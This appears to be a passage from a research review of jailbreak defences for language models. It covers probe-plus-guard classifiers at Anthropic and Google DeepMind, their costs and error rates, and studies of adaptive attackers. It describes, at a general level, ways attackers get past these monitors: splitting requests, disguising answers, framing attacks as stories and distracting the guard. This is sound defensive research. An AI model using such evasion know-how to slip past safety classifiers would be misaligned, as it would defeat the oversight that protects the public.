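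In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried both probes and partly retrained copies of the target model to reduce computation. A copy shares the target's early layers and branches off near the end, where the defender retrains one or more layers to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. These copies are the closest published method to a latent defender for language models, but they learn from labelled examples of harmful requests and output a classification instead of a distance.

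With only the last layer retrained, the copy performed about as well as a separate guard a quarter of the target's size. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The best probes' performance fell between that of separate guards using 2% and 9% of the target's computation. Anthropic keeps the real amounts of computation secret, but the paper uses illustrative figures of 4.25% of the target's computation for the retrained layer and 0.1% for a basic probe.

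One of these probes smooths the scores so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm:

averageₜ = 0.5 · scoreₜ + 0.5 · averageₜ₋₁

The average starts at zero, and the probe uses the highest value it reaches. One token with a score of 1 among zeros raises it to 0.5. Three in a row raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, only the run of three would trigger an alarm. A plain average over the whole prompt worked much worse on long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changes it.

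### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combine a probe with a separate guard in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that testers could get past the original system by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts or disguising the answer, so they replaced its two guards with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. The finding also shows a limit of SelfDefend, whose guard sees only the prompt.

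The new probe reads all the target's layers while the target generates text. Training it is awkward because each example has a single label for the whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. The training program therefore weights each position by e^z, where z is the probe's smoothed score there before conversion to a probability. If an early position scores −3 and a later one +3, the later one gets 99.8% of their combined weight, so the probe can classify the early part as harmless with almost no penalty.

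In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · guard score

The extra computation for a two-stage system is the first stage's computation plus the second stage's multiplied by the share of traffic passed on to it. If the probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the target, the guard uses 25% as much, and the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total is about 1.5% of the target's computation. The 0.1% and 25% are illustrative, but Cunningham and colleagues measured the 5.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic puts the real total at roughly 1% on the larger Claude Opus 4.

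The table compares four designs that the group tested. A jailbreak is high-risk here if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
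| One guard that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well documented. The evidence that the last design is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on testers finding only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If they found such jailbreaks at the same rate as for the first design, they would still find one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. At the third design's rate, this would happen nearly half the time. The designs also protected different models, and the group changed the testers' questions and rewards over the course of the testing.

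The refusal rate is a strength. It was 0.05% over a month of real traffic, or one refusal in 2,000 conversations. Hardly any users ask for weapons, so most of these refusals are probably false alarms, but they are rare.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different guards ranked about 7,000 conversations in which testers had tried to jailbreak a model. Two separate guards' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a separate guard's. Averaging the probe with one guard stopped more attacks than averaging two guards. These results are evidence that a probe and a guard have different weaknesses. They don't show whether either shares the target's weaknesses, because the detectors were compared only with each other.

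### Probes for Gemini

In Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) directly compared reading a model's activations with asking the same model for a judgement. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also prompted the model to act as its own guard by classifying the same requests.

Very long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in long code. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest one. They trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

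| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests rejected | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions rejected | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
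| Weighted error overall | 2.04% | 2.64% |

The overall figure weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it looks much better than most of the rows. By this measure, the probe is slightly worse than the model's own judgement but costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

The rows show that the two methods often fail on different kinds of prompts, even though both depend on the same model. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the other 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

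### Attackers who adapt

The 2025 and 2026 evidence on informed attackers is discouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent language-model defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every scenario.

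Nasr and colleagues blame weak testing. Developers often reuse a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a standard automated attack without adapting it to the defence. Carlini and Wagner had found the same mistake in work on image detectors eight years earlier.

Wang and colleagues tested SelfDefend more thoroughly, since some of their attacks targeted the guard directly. Automated attacks on the whole system succeeded up to 27% of the time with the tuned guards, and attempts to distract the guard succeeded about a fifth of the time. But the researchers used existing attack methods and had no human testers attack the finished system, so a determined attacker could well succeed more often.

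Anthropic's tests are stronger in this respect because people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. However, experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find jailbreaks that worked across all the questions against the earlier design, which had two guards in sequence.

Anthropic has published conflicting views on whether probes are hard to fool. Its 2026 summary claims that an attacker can trick the model's output far more easily than its internal activations. The earlier paper on reusing activations warns that probes might be less robust than separate guards under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. The evidence seems to favor the warning. Carlini and Wagner fooled several image detectors that read hidden activations, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly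 reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ don't show which view is right, since the attackers faced the probe and the guard together.

### Lessons from image classifiers

The clearest lesson from image classifiers for language models is to try using the protected model's own layers before building a copy. Small heads on an image classifier's layers provided much of the benefit of retraining, and for language models a probe or a single retrained layer did as well as much larger separate guards. The reason to add a separate guard is that it makes different mistakes, and a two-stage system needs to run it on only a small part of the traffic.

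Evasion also has drawbacks for attackers in both fields. An image attacker has to distort the picture more, and a jailbreak that disguises its request and answer can make the model less capable. One such jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. A guard can therefore be useful even if attackers get past it, as long as the answers they get are bad enough. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's capability less.

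Other results from image classifiers are harder to apply to language models. Attackers can change a pixel by any small amount, but in text they have to replace whole tokens, and one new token may change the output unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues therefore consider gradient-based attacks unreliable for language models, and skilled people still often do better than automated methods. Training guards to have gradients at right angles, which reduced the transfer of attacks between image classifiers, might do little against a person who thinks of a new way to disguise an attack.

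Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification has no obvious equivalent here either. The proof relies on a distance within which the correct label stays the same. The number of altered words can't serve as that distance, because adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged.

The San Diego group's central idea, learning only from legitimate inputs, remains largely untested on language models. The tuned guards and probes described here all learn from examples of harmful requests. Legitimate conversations are so varied that they may not form tight clusters, and a detector of unusual prompts might reject an odd but innocent question. These studies also don't test a chain of guards in which each trains on what the previous one handles badly. The experiment with retrained layers comes closest, but it used a fixed set of attacks,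 so it can't show whether retraining more of the copy would help against someone trying to fool it.
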